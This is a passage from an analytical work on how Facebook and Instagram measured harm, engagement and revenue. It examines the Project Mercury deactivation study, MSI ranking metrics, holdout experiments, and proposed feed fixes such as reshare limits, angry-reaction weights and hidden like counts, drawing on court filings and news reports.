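The larger part of the gap comes from what the company defines as a violation. A photo of a very fit stranger breaks no rule, and neither do most of the posts that teenagers told Facebook's researchers they compared themselves with. Bullying is also hard to count because reviewers can lack the context to recognize it. If a classmate comments "Nice of you to come" under a photo of a party Nora wasn't invited to, Nora understands the insult, but a reviewer who has never met either of them would see a friendly comment and leave it up.

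Arturo Béjar, a former senior safety engineer at Meta, has made this gap his main criticism of the company. He publicized an internal Instagram survey that asked users directly about recent bad experiences, whether or not any post had broken a rule. Newsit's *Η Meta σε δίκη σταθμό* (2026) reports that he was the first witness when a group of American states took Meta to trial in August 2026. Meta had tried to keep him from testifying, partly because he had deleted Signal messages with other former employees, but the judge refused. The deletions may affect how much to trust his account of what managers said, but they have little bearing on his point about measurement, which anyone can check by comparing the two definitions.

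Surveys of bad experiences also have weaknesses, because people forget and define bullying differently. Someone who had a terrible week may be more willing to answer, or may have left the app and never get the question. Facebook pointed out that the deep dive's question about mental health posts did not record how often people had seen them or in what context, so a supportive post by someone recovering from depression would count the same as a post encouraging self-harm. A survey can therefore overstate harm. A count of violations understates it, and is still the wrong figure for judging whether teenagers are all right, because a team could reduce it to zero without changing the posts that most teenagers complained about.

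### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta tried a deactivation study, in which people give up an app for a while and researchers see how they feel. Studies of this kind usually use random assignment. The public knows about Meta's study through *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts that are suing Meta and other companies in a federal court in California. The brief draws on internal documents obtained in discovery.

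Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a project called Mercury. Users who gave up Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others, according to the documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). News reports differ on whether the study also covered Instagram. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) describes a study of both apps, while Insurance Journal mentions only Facebook. The result they both report is for Facebook.

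According to the brief, Meta did not publish the findings, called off further work, and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. But Dawn reports that employees privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison," one researcher allegedly wrote, with an unhappy-face emoji. Another compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies learning from their own research that "cigs were bad" and telling nobody.

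Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts on X described in IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026), he wrote that the result came from a pilot for a larger study, and that the pilot had found only that quitting Facebook improved the mood of people who already thought it was bad for them. According to Fast Company, he implied that the disappointment inside the company was about failing to overcome "expectation effects" and had nothing to do with the findings about Facebook.

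Expectation effects are a serious difficulty. In a drug trial, researchers give the comparison group a sugar pill so that nobody knows who has the real drug. Nobody can hide from a woman that she has stopped using Facebook. If she has read for years that social media is bad for her, she may feel better simply because she thinks she has done something healthy, or she may give the answer she thinks the researchers want. The measured improvement *D* is then a sum,

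$$D=U+E$$

where *U* is the effect of a week without Facebook and *E* is the effect of believing that the week would help. The pilot could measure *D*, but Meta needed *U*.

Stone's summary does not establish that *E* was the larger part. Even if the improvement in the pilot occurred mostly among people who believed Facebook was bad for them, accurate self-knowledge would explain this as well as expectation would. People who have noticed that they feel worse after an hour on Facebook will tend to believe it is bad for them, and they should also gain the most from stopping.

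Researchers can tell, at least roughly, whether people feel better because quitting Facebook helped them or because they feel virtuous for having quit. They could ask another group to give up something else with a bad reputation, such as sugary drinks, and see whether their mood improves as much. They could measure outcomes that depend less on self-reports, such as sleep. They could also run the study for longer, since feeling virtuous should wear off after a few weeks, while real relief might last. These checks would have required more research, and the pilot's flaws were a better reason not to announce that Facebook causes depression than to stop studying the question.

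Meta handled the 2020 election studies, which included the experiment with chronological feeds, very differently that same year. It designed the research with outside academics. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, names Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker as the leaders of that team, and they chose 15 more researchers themselves. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the company had no authority to restrict their findings, favourable or not. If Mercury had had the same terms, researchers would have debated the pilot's faults in public instead of lawyers disputing them.

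### What deactivation can tell us about teenagers

The election project also produced a published study of deactivation and mood. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned adult users of Facebook and Instagram to leave the app for some weeks before the election. They found a small improvement in how happy, anxious or depressed people said they felt. This lends some support to Mercury's result, which was in the same direction, because the outside researchers had no reason to protect or damage Meta and planned their study in the open. But their participants also knew that they had quit, so expectations may still have influenced their answers, and the weeks before a bitter election may have been an unusually good time to be off social media.

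Both studies compare using an app with whatever people did instead. Someone who gives up Facebook and spends the time with friends may feel better than someone who moves to another app with the same arguments on it. Both studies also tested the whole product, not just the ranking. A person who deactivates Facebook loses her groups, event invitations and birthday reminders along with the ranked feed. If she feels better, the ranking may have been responsible, or she may just have benefited from a break from everything else on the app.

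The evidence is even weaker for teenagers. The published study enrolled adults. Dawn's report of the Mercury documents gives no ages, and the effect it describes is for Facebook, which few teenagers were using. Teenagers may well be at least as sensitive to other people's opinions as adults are, but this is only a suspicion, and they also rely on these apps more to keep in touch with friends.

That reliance complicates any experiment on single users. Destinee Ramos, who was 17, told Wells and colleagues that during the pandemic teenagers had to use Instagram if they wanted friends to see what they were doing. A girl who quits alone may miss plans and jokes, and feel worse because everyone else is still there. If her whole class quit, they would make plans some other way. Instagram could therefore harm teenagers as a group even if an experiment found that individual teenagers who left were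 no happier. The harm could also be milder than an experiment suggested, if those who quit mostly enjoyed a break from friends who kept posting.

This uncertainty is relevant to the school districts' accusation, in their brief, that Meta told Congress it had no ability to quantify whether its products were harmful to teenage girls. Meta probably did not have a sound estimate. Its surveys of girls had not measured causes, and its deactivation pilot, as far as the reports describe it, was not about girls. But saying it had no ability to produce an estimate is a stronger claim, and the company had millions of teenage users, a research staff, and long experience assigning people to different versions of its apps. An experiment on minors would have needed parental consent and careful supervision, a real obstacle but one that medical researchers regularly deal with.

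Outside researchers disagree about how much Meta's internal studies reveal about harm. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue from seven lines of evidence that the harm is large enough to show up in whole populations. *Mountains of Evidence*, published on After Babel, announced a catalogue of 31 of the internal studies and called the deactivation experiment the most incriminating. Paul Marsden, the psychologist who runs Digital Wellbeing, published the leaked slides but described them as opinion polls that provide no evidence of Instagram's impact on mental health. He thought any effects were likely to be small and sometimes positive.

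Marsden is right about what the surveys can prove, but "no evidence" goes too far. If a third of the patients with a rash blamed a particular soap, a doctor would not conclude that the soap had caused it, but she would take the complaint more seriously than if none had mentioned soap, and she would arrange a test. The number of studies in the catalogue should matter little either way, because thirty surveys that all ask people to judge the app's effect on themselves share the same weakness, and agreement among them does little to remove it. A few well-run experiments with teenagers would be stronger evidence than all of them, particularly if whole schools took part.

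## Which figures rose, which fell, and what they could show

Besides complaints and surveys, Facebook's managers had test results for the News Feed and running counts of visits, daily users and revenue. Most of those figures were good in the first year of MSI.

### The first year

Facebook tested the new ranking's effects in August 2018, seven months after the launch. According to Hagey and Horwitz, who reviewed the internal memos, people spent less time on the platform, comments fell less steeply than before, and the number of daily active people mostly improved. Zuckerberg had predicted the drop in time spent when he announced the change, so managers had no reason to treat that drop as a failure.

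In a note dated 6 November 2019, Facebook researchers looked back over 2018 and called MSI "beneficial for most metrics", both worldwide and in the United States and Canada. According to Metz, they credited it with more likes and comments between users, more daily users, more revenue and more time spent looking at the feed.

Both accounts can be true, the one in which comments were still falling and the one in which interactions increased. A test compares people who have the new ranking with people who don't, and both groups may be commenting less than a year earlier. Suppose a group of users wrote 100 comments a day in the summer of 2017. A year later, a similar group on the old ranking writes 80 and a group on the new one writes 88. The new ranking has raised comments by 10 percent, although they are 12 percent lower than a year earlier.

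The conflict about time spent is harder to resolve. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz reports that time in the feed rose. Users also spend time in groups, on profiles and watching videos elsewhere in the app. If someone's daily time on Facebook fell from 50 minutes to 48 while their time in the feed rose from 30 to 32, both reports would be right. The dates also differ, since the memos describe tests in one month and the note covers a year. But neither report gives the size of the change or defines what the analysts counted, so this is only the most likely explanation.

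### Where the figures got worse

In April 2018 Facebook found that its reliance on MSI was "hurting" the number of people in India who used the app each day on Android phones. According to the November 2019 note, the company could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and putting more recommended videos in the feed. By the end of September 2018 Facebook had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" that combined MSI with "appropriate amounts of video".

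This was a quick response to a bad figure, and it fits poorly with the public explanation of the change. The research Facebook had cited against passive viewing gave no reason to exempt those 11 countries. When daily use and the wellbeing argument conflicted, the company seems to have put daily use first.

Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", and that ranking public content was a better one. The team had found that raising the score no longer brought more visits, not that MSI had reduced them. Its wording suggests that some of the staff valued meaningful interactions partly as a way to get people to open the app.

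Earlier, in the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Hagey and Horwitz give no percentage and mention no comparison group. People often dislike a redesign at first. Some of the unhappiness may also have been with the company, because 2018 was the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted in its *Memorandum Opinion* on the government's antitrust case against Meta that the scandal caused the biggest drop in public sentiment in Facebook's history. Still, the surveys came closer than any usage figure to measuring whether the change had done what Zuckerberg promised.

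### "An article of faith"

"Is Ranking Good?", written by a Facebook employee in May 2018, answered "Probably". It said that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook", because so many experiments had supported ranking that people often took its value as "an article of faith" (the slides are in Cameron and colleagues).

The employee questioned whether the experiments had measured everything that mattered, including the loose friendships that ranking encouraged, but did not dispute the experiments themselves. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* quotes another worry from the presentation, that ranking by engagement "runs the risk of favoring the problematic" because problematic posts are often more engaging.

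An ordinary test of ranking would miss the damage to friendships. Someone who has had a ranked feed for eight years may have 600 "friends", most of whom she barely remembers. If Facebook switches off her ranking for a month, she gets posts from all 600 and quickly finds the feed unbearable. She might have liked an unranked feed well enough if she had never had a reason to add 500 of those friends. The test would correctly show that she uses Facebook less without ranking, but that would be partly because ranking had encouraged her to add so many friends.

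Three months earlier, in February 2018, a Facebook researcher had run a test of this kind by all but switching off ranking for 0.05 percent of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), drawing on Kantrowitz's report, gives the main results. Engagement dropped significantly, and people hid 50 percent more posts. They saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. But they also spent more time scrolling, apparently looking for something interesting, and saw more advertisements, and Facebook's revenue from the feed went up.

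Techdirt presents this as evidence against the charge that Facebook ranks posts purely for profit. It is reasonable evidence about the short run, but Techdirt concedes that annoyed users might eventually have left, which would have reduced revenue. Time in the feed and revenue both rose while people liked the feed less, and the November 2019 note listed the same two figures among MSI's benefits. A rise in either under MSI could therefore mean that people were enjoying the feed more or that they had to scroll further to find a post they wanted.

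The increase in daily users is better evidence for MSI, since people have less reason to return to a feed that wastes their time. But more comments mean more notifications, which can also bring people back. Maya may open the app four times in an evening because someone keeps replying to her about the school, and regret it each time.

### Users and revenue

Facebook's published totals are much easier to find than its test results. The table gives revenue for the whole company, including Instagram, but daily users for Facebook alone.

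| Year | Company revenue | Daily users of Facebook at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $86.0 billion | about 1.84 billion |
| 2021 | $117.9 billion | 1.93 billion |
| 2022 | $116.6 billion | 2 billion |
| 2025 | $201.0 billion | over 2 billion |

The revenue figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Meta's 2021 results. The 2020 user figure is calculated from the 5 percent growth over the following year reported in Shacknews' *Facebook (FB) 1.93 billion Daily Active Users misses Wall Street Q4 2021* (2022). Meta announced that Facebook had reached two billion users with its 2022 results, and MarketBeat reports the latest figure from Zuckerberg's call with investors in January 2026. Meta's headline count is now the number of people who use at least one of its apps each day, which it reported as 3.58 billion for December 2025. That total can grow through Instagram and WhatsApp even if Facebook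 shrinks.

These are the figures of a very successful company, but they can't show that a ranking change in 2018 was a success. Revenue in particular depends on a great deal besides the feed. It is roughly the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad. In 2025 the number of ads rose by 12 percent and the price by 9 percent, which together account for the year's 22 percent growth in revenue:

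$$1.12\times 1.09\approx 1.22$$

The price of an ad depends on how much advertisers will pay and how well Meta matches ads to people. The number of ads depends partly on how many Meta puts between posts. In 2021, revenue grew by 37 percent and Facebook's daily users by only 5 percent, so most of the extra money cannot have come from more people using Facebook. Revenue also kept growing while Meta's apps lost share to competitors. Zuckerberg testified in 2025 that Facebook and Instagram's share of the time people spend on social media had "gone down meaningfully", according to Social Media Today.

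In its antitrust case, the Federal Trade Commission argued that Meta's high profits showed it was a monopoly. The judge replied that good advertising technology, risky investments that paid off or capable management could equally explain the profits. Any of these could also explain Meta's high revenue after 2018, whether MSI helped, hurt or made no difference.

The number of daily users is more closely tied to the feed, but it is still a poor guide to the effects of ranking. Facebook had been growing since 2004, so if it would have gained 6 percent more users in a year and a bad ranking change drove away 1 percent, the total would still rise by about 5 percent and set a record. Losses in particular places also don't show in the worldwide figure. *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021) describes stagnating user growth and shrinking engagement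 in the United States and Europe while the company pushed for growth elsewhere. In an internal document from November 2020, young adults called Facebook "boring, misleading and negative".

Declines in users and revenue don't show that MSI hurt the business, just as the earlier growth didn't show that it helped. Facebook's daily users fell for the first time in the last quarter of 2021, from 1.930 to 1.929 billion (Moyo, 2022, *Meta shares tank amid Facebook global daily user decline*), and the company's revenue fell by 1 percent in 2022. By then TikTok had been in the American market for more than three years, so competition may have contributed to both declines.

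### What a holdout can show

A randomized experiment rules out these other causes, because TikTok and the advertising market affect both groups alike. The antitrust case made several of Meta's experiments public. When Instagram introduced Reels, short videos that an algorithm recommends, it withheld them from a control group. According to the court, people with Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on Instagram, opened it over 10 percent more often and were about 5 percent less likely to stop using it. An equivalent experiment on Facebook had similar results. Facebook also showed some users 20 percent more posts from friends and others 20 percent fewer, and the time they spent hardly changed for either group.

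The court inferred that what users "really seem to want is Reels", even though they said in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends. This reasoning was sensible in an antitrust case, where the judge had to decide what draws people to an app, but it is much weaker as a claim about what is good for them. The test with friends' posts measured time spent, so its result would have been the same if the extra posts had made people less lonely without changing how long they stayed.

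Usage may also be a rather insensitive measure. In one Instagram survey, the two most common complaints were about too many ads, yet a small group of Facebook users who see no ads spend only 7 percent more time there. The court concluded that people mind ads only slightly, partly because fewer than 0.01 percent of users have taken up the paid, ad-free version that Meta offers in Europe. But someone who opens Facebook out of habit, or because all her relatives are on it, will put up with a lot before she uses it less. If removing every ad changes time spent by only 7 percent, a feed could become noticeably more quarrelsome without much effect on that figure.

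Facebook could ask people in both groups how they feel, and it did survey the holdout for its 2018 ranking. The court had little faith in the company's regular surveys, which ask whether Facebook cares about its users and is good for the world. Meta's executives testified that the answers mostly reflect news coverage. For example, scores rose when Zuckerberg announced he would give away much of his wealth, and they vary widely between countries where the apps are identical. This is a strong objection to judging the product by such questions, but a weaker one to the surveys of summer 2018, in which people assessed their own feeds.

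The court also cited a Meta study that found no consistent effect of sentiment on posting, commenting or advertising revenue. This result counts against the surveys only if usage is a good measure of quality. If people keep using a product they have come to dislike, a survey that correctly detects their dislike will predict their behaviour badly. The Federal Trade Commission similarly argued that dissatisfied users who stayed had nowhere else to go. The judge rejected this argument because people had been moving to other apps "in droves".

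A holdout cannot measure effects on people who don't use the product. The nurses at the clinic in Ana's rumour may not have Facebook accounts. If patients stay away because of the rumour, the nurses lose work and the patients go without treatment, but a comparison of Facebook users' visits and comments will not show either loss. To count such harm, the company would have to measure something other than use of its app. Tristan Harris testified in 2021 that the company had briefly tried setting teams goals based on social impact and then given up. When Senator Coons raised this in his written questions, Meta answered that its goals and incentives served "building the best app over the long term".

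### What became of friends' posts

In 2018, Zuckerberg wanted a feed built around friends and family. By January 2025, Americans were spending 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends, according to company records that the court cites. The Facebook share had fallen by almost a quarter in two years, from about 22 percent. Fewer than 15 percent of the posts in the Facebook feed were friends' original posts, though another internal count, which may include reshares, was 25 percent. Most of the time went to video, and Reels, which come entirely from accounts the user doesn't follow, had become the most-used part of the app.

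The court attributed the shift to several causes. Faster and cheaper mobile data made video practical, recommendation algorithms improved, and TikTok showed how popular an app full of strangers' videos could be. People also began messaging group chats instead of posting to hundreds of acquaintances. An internal Instagram presentation called it "unlikely" that ranking had caused the decline in friends' posts, because the app was running out of such posts to show. Meta had a reason to stress all this, since it won the case by persuading the judge that it competes with TikTok and YouTube, and that argument was stronger the less its apps depended on friends. But memos written before 2018, and so before the case, also describe the decline in personal posting.

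MSI was supposed to reverse that decline but did not do so for long. Nobody knows how much people would have posted under the old ranking, so MSI may still have slowed the decline. The employee who asked whether ranking was good had already offered one explanation, that people with too many loose ties share less about themselves. In an April 2022 email thread, Meta executives discussed how "stale" many users' friend lists had become. The court attributed this to people who joined more than a decade ago having made new friends since and kept the old ones on Facebook. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments made public in the case do not distinguish between them.

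### Time as a target

Meta's interest in time spent came up again in February 2026, when Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman who says she became addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, confronted him with his statement to Congress that Instagram's staff had no goals for increasing the time people spend on it. Munis (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s entourage threatened with contempt for wearing Meta AI glasses*, reports that Lanier produced internal documents showing an aim to raise users' daily time on Instagram to 40 minutes in 2023 and 46 minutes in 2026, a 15 percent increase between the two targets.

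Lanier also showed a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing time spent by 12 percent the following year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Other documents described goals for the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old, as Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports.

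He generally answered that the company used to have goals for time spent but had moved away from them to focus on usefulness. The 2015 email is consistent with that. The figures for 2023 and 2026 are harder to reconcile with it, unless they were forecasts and not targets. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for nearly 15 years, says in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) that staff often expressed growth goals as "maximizing engagement, opens per day, and time spent". She has a grievance against Meta, which she is now suing, but the antitrust judge who ruled in the company's favour had also written that its goal is to get people to spend as much time on its apps as possible.

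Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that nobody disputed that Meta had sought engagement, but that the plaintiff would have to prove much more to win. Instagram's targets for time spent are not evidence of addiction, and they don't show how Facebook judged its feed in 2018.

Zuckerberg defended the company's approach with the "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable to them. That may often be true, but people can also use something more when it becomes less valuable. In February 2018, users whose feeds Facebook had stopped ranking scrolled for longer because they had trouble finding anything they wanted to read.

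## Proposed fixes and the figures they were judged by

### Removing the ranking altogether

The February 2018 test, in which Facebook almost entirely switched off ranking for a small group of users, is also relevant to critics' proposals. In testimony quoted by Social Media Today, Haugen told Congress that if the law made Facebook responsible for its ranking decisions, "I think they would get rid of engagement-based ranking." Other critics want to bring back the old feed, which showed the newest posts first.

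The test results weigh against removing ranking entirely. Group posts dominated the top of the feed, and people saw many more posts from pages they didn't follow. According to Techdirt, the researcher wrote that Facebook normally reduces the distribution of such page posts "massively" because users complain about their quality. The ranking had been limiting posts that people disliked as well as promoting posts that made them argue.

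Neither account of the test mentions a measure of anger or false content, so the reported results can't show whether an unranked feed is less divisive. People would also adapt, as Social Media Today points out, by unfollowing noisy pages and leaving groups, while spammers would learn to exploit the new order. Haugen criticized ranking by engagement, but a feed can also be ranked by survey answers or the quality of sources. Most of the fixes Facebook's staff proposed kept the ranking and changed what it rewarded.

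### Reshares

The data scientist who proposed limiting deep reshares in April 2019 was worried about incentives as well as how fast posts spread. He wrote in a memo, which Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, that political operatives and publishers "rely more on negativity and sensationalism" because recent changes favoured reshares. If posts stopped gaining from long reshare chains, operatives and publishers would have less reason to write them that way.

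Hagey and Horwitz don't report a test result or a decision on his proposal, but Facebook did adopt a version of it in at least two countries. A team member commented under Facebook's *Big Levers* note that the company had launched demotions for reshare depth in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found them effective against inflammatory content. The comment gives no figures, and nothing in the leaked record shows a worldwide launch.

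The company went further with downstream MSI, the points for likely responses further down a chain of reshares. After early tests showed less false content spreading, Facebook removed those points for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. This corrected the 2018 score on two of the subjects where false posts do the most damage. The launch note that Cameron and colleagues list is titled "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health", so engineers may have replaced the points with another signal. No public document shows how much the change reduced comments, visits or MSI.

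Its weakness was that a classifier first had to recognise a post as civic or health-related. Ana's rumour about the clinic loses its downstream points only if the classifier recognises it, which depends on how well the classifier handles the language it is written in. According to the *Big Levers* note, the civic classifier had poor coverage in many of the countries Facebook considered most at risk.

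### April 2020

The obvious next step was to remove downstream MSI for every post, which would not require a classifier. Anna Stepanov's team presented this to Zuckerberg in April 2020. By then Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Stepanov wrote to colleagues afterwards, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

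That condition was hard to meet, because MSI counts comments and reshares, and downstream MSI lifted posts that were likely to draw them. In the earlier example, the rumour was worth 0.4 points for Ben's own likely responses and 1.2 for those of people further down the chain. Suppose a friend's holiday photo is worth 0.5 points to Ben and nobody would reshare it. Without downstream MSI the photo ranks above the rumour. If Ben has time for only one of them, the expected count falls by

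$$(0.4+1.2)-0.5=1.1$$

points. The loss is the same whether the missing comments would have been thanks for a useful warning or a quarrel about vaccines. Some of what the company would have recorded as the cost of the fix was therefore the spread that the fix was meant to prevent.

Zuckerberg had some reason for caution. A change to all content would also slow the spread of appeals for missing children, fundraisers and ordinary news, and people in the 2020 election experiment learned less news when researchers removed reshares from their feeds. He did allow testing, and the condition Stepanov recorded left room for a small loss of MSI because it ruled out only a "material" one. But the condition applied to total MSI, which did not distinguish a lost reshare of a fundraiser from a lost reshare of a hoax.

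Time describes another proposal that staff put to Zuckerberg that month, in a presentation titled "Big ideas to reduce prevalence of bad content". It concerned "manufactured virality", the practice of building a large audience for a page by copying posts that have already gone viral elsewhere. Such pages often moved on to misinformation or financial scams. They accounted for 64 percent of misinformation views on pages but only 19 percent of all page views. A view of one of these pages was therefore

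$$\frac{0.64/0.19}{0.36/0.81}\approx 7.6$$

times as likely to be a view of misinformation as a view of any other page.

The team wanted to rank these pages lower. It didn't expect people to log in less often each day or give fewer likes to other posts as a result, and it noted that Facebook already had a rule against the practice but enforced it inconsistently. After hearing Zuckerberg's feedback, the team "deprioritized" the work in favour of projects with "a clearer integrity impact". Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told Time that researchers had pursued the idea, that first results showed no significant impact, and that the researchers were free to continue.

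His account is plausible, since the presentation had said the benefit needed more research. Some researchers also thought acting against these pages might lower MSI, although Time does not report that Zuckerberg raised this. He approved several other suggestions in the same meeting, including "personalized demotions", which rank posts lower for particular users based on their own feedback.

### Countries at high risk

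The *Big Levers* experiment would have tested two limits on reshares and the removal of downstream MSI from all posts in high-risk countries. Zuckerberg had declined to make that removal everywhere. The team claimed "proven effects" on misinformation for all three measures. It intended them for crises and thought such measures caught more of the content that could lead to violence than any classifier did.

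Any careful experimenter records side effects, so the plan to track MSI and sessions is not damning in itself. The team also meant to track "essential content", presumably useful posts that such blunt interventions might suppress. The note doesn't specify how much MSI the company would give up for a given reduction in incitement. It was written before the month-long test, and the results are not public.

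### The angry reaction

Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction over about three years. Merrill and Oremus report that in 2018 the company cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four, and that in April 2019 it introduced a way to demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions. The documents don't make clear how the company used it or what it achieved.

By July 2019 staff were proposing to cut several reactions to the value of a like or to nothing. A version from late 2019 would have kept "love" and "sad" at four because they were safer. One employee called this an easy fix that raised "fewer policy concerns" than trying to identify toxic comments. The change required executives to accept that emotions could have different values, and they rejected a worldwide launch at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out," a staff member wrote later. When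 the idea came up again in a debate about protecting democratic norms, someone suggested removing the angry button, but the weights stayed the same.

In 2020 new research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook cut the weight of all the reactions to 1.5 likes. In a July 2020 proposal that Metz quotes, Facebook staff then compared weights of 0 and 0.5 for "angry". They consulted the communications department "to see if one is more externally defendable" and chose zero. The change took effect around the end of September, when "love" and "sad" rose to two likes.

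Users' activity was unaffected, according to one of the documents that Merrill and Oremus read. They conclude that "there wasn't a trade-off after all". For the last step this is hardly surprising. With the weekly counts from 2020, in billions, and a weight of 1.5, angry reactions supplied

$$\frac{0.429\times 1.5}{0.429\times 1.5+11\times 1.5+63\times 1}\approx 0.008$$

or 0.8 percent of the points from angry reactions, "love" and likes together. Comments would make the share smaller still. Removing so few points could reduce misinformation, because angry reactions were concentrated on bad posts, and still leave total activity almost unchanged.

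But the result doesn't show that every such fix could have been made without reducing activity. Nobody has reported what happened to activity when the weight fell from 4 to 1.5 for all reactions, and a large cut to the points for comments would have changed the feed much more. The same revision also changed how the company calculated MSI. Once an angry reaction is worth nothing, a fall in angry reactions can't lower the score. The finding about activity is therefore useful if it refers to what users did and not to the revised score.

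### "Bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) contains the clearest record of a team weakening a fix to protect a usage figure. Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad, which alarmed some employees. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts.

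In early tests people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to a summary on the internal network, and this "motivated us to try a different approach". In the next experiment the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. A larger number of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

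A simplified feed shows why a broad, mild demotion is cheaper than a narrow, severe one. Suppose a bad post is at the top with a score of 100, the posts below it score 99, 98, 97 and so on, and each place higher in the feed brings the same amount of extra attention. Moving the bad post down *n* places puts it below posts that were worth 1, 2, 3 and up to *n* points less, so the loss in expected engagement is proportional to

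$$1+2+\dots+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

Moving one bad post down 20 places uses 210 units. Moving two bad posts in separate feeds down ten places each uses 55 units per post, or 110 in total. Both approaches move bad posts down 20 places in total, but the second uses about half as many units. It was therefore sensible engineering, provided the posts in the larger set really were bad.

However, Facebook's second version did not keep the full benefit. Roose and colleagues don't say how much sessions fell or how much the amount of harmful content differed, so readers can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The reason for the drop in sessions is also unclear. People may have missed posts they enjoyed even while calling them bad for the world, or they may have had fewer quarrels to check on.

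Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne said that the effect on time spent was never the only reason for a change to the feed, and that the employees who had talked to the reporters had no authority over decisions. His statement is compatible with the summary, because the team's reason for wanting the strong version was different from its reason for giving it up.

### Hiding like counts

Project Daisy is the only fix here whose measured commercial cost is public in any detail. Facebook and Instagram announced it in November 2019. The prototype hid a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it, so that teenagers would worry less about how their posts compared.

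On Instagram, revenue fell by 1.0 percent, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, and ad clicks fell by 0.9 percent. Engagement fell significantly among teenagers and users overall. Likes became less important to people, and those who tried the feature reported benefits for themselves and others. They also found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and some used popularity as a guide to quality. One person said he would skip a meme with no visible likes but might read one with a hundred thousand.

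Facebook tested the feature only in Australia, where teenagers responded much as they had on Instagram. Older users had hardly worried about likes before the test. Visits, feed views and posts all declined. The revenue estimate, a fall of 0.23 percent with a margin of 2.29, was too imprecise to be useful.

The researchers tentatively recommended launching on Instagram but not on Facebook. They admitted that their findings only weakly supported a launch and that the decision was a matter of judgement. They cited praise from policymakers, journalists and academics as a reason to launch. The team planned the Instagram launch for 3 March 2020, but it did not happen. A later document gave the options of launching the feature after more research and adjustments or blocking it because it missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram offered the feature in May 2021 as a setting that users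 had to turn on.

The company explained that some people liked the change and others found it annoying, and its research supports this. An optional setting suits that disagreement. Because people seldom change their defaults, it also reduces the commercial cost and misses teenagers who would have benefited but never looked for the setting. The documents show that revenue was one reason for blocking the launch, but not that it was the deciding one. The benefit was also modest, and might not have justified a default that many users disliked.

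### Emergency measures in 2020 and 2021

Days after the November 2020 US presidential election, employees told Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were going viral. He agreed to their proposal to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score Facebook assigns to publishers, which usually plays a minor role in the feed. Roose and colleagues reported that CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, while hyperpartisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, lost reach.

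This was one of the "break glass" measures Facebook had prepared for a contested election. At a staff meeting, some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, told reporters that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent". John Hegeman, who ran the feed, said the company would study the experiments even if it rolled them back.

Zuckerberg approved the change although nobody was sure how it would affect time spent. He had applied a different standard in April, when a possible loss of MSI was enough to rule out a broad launch. It is reasonable to keep an emergency measure like this temporary, because permanently boosting publishers according to Facebook's own secret scores would give the company a great deal of power over the press. But if the usual ranking is too risky for the week after an election, it may also be too risky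 in the months before one.

By January 2021 Facebook had undone some of its safety measures, and it hurriedly brought measures back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About Donald Trump* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes staff overwhelmed by reports of posts calling for violence. On the day of the attack, Instagram employees wrote that the platform had "no existing" protections against inciting content in places such as its list of popular hashtags.

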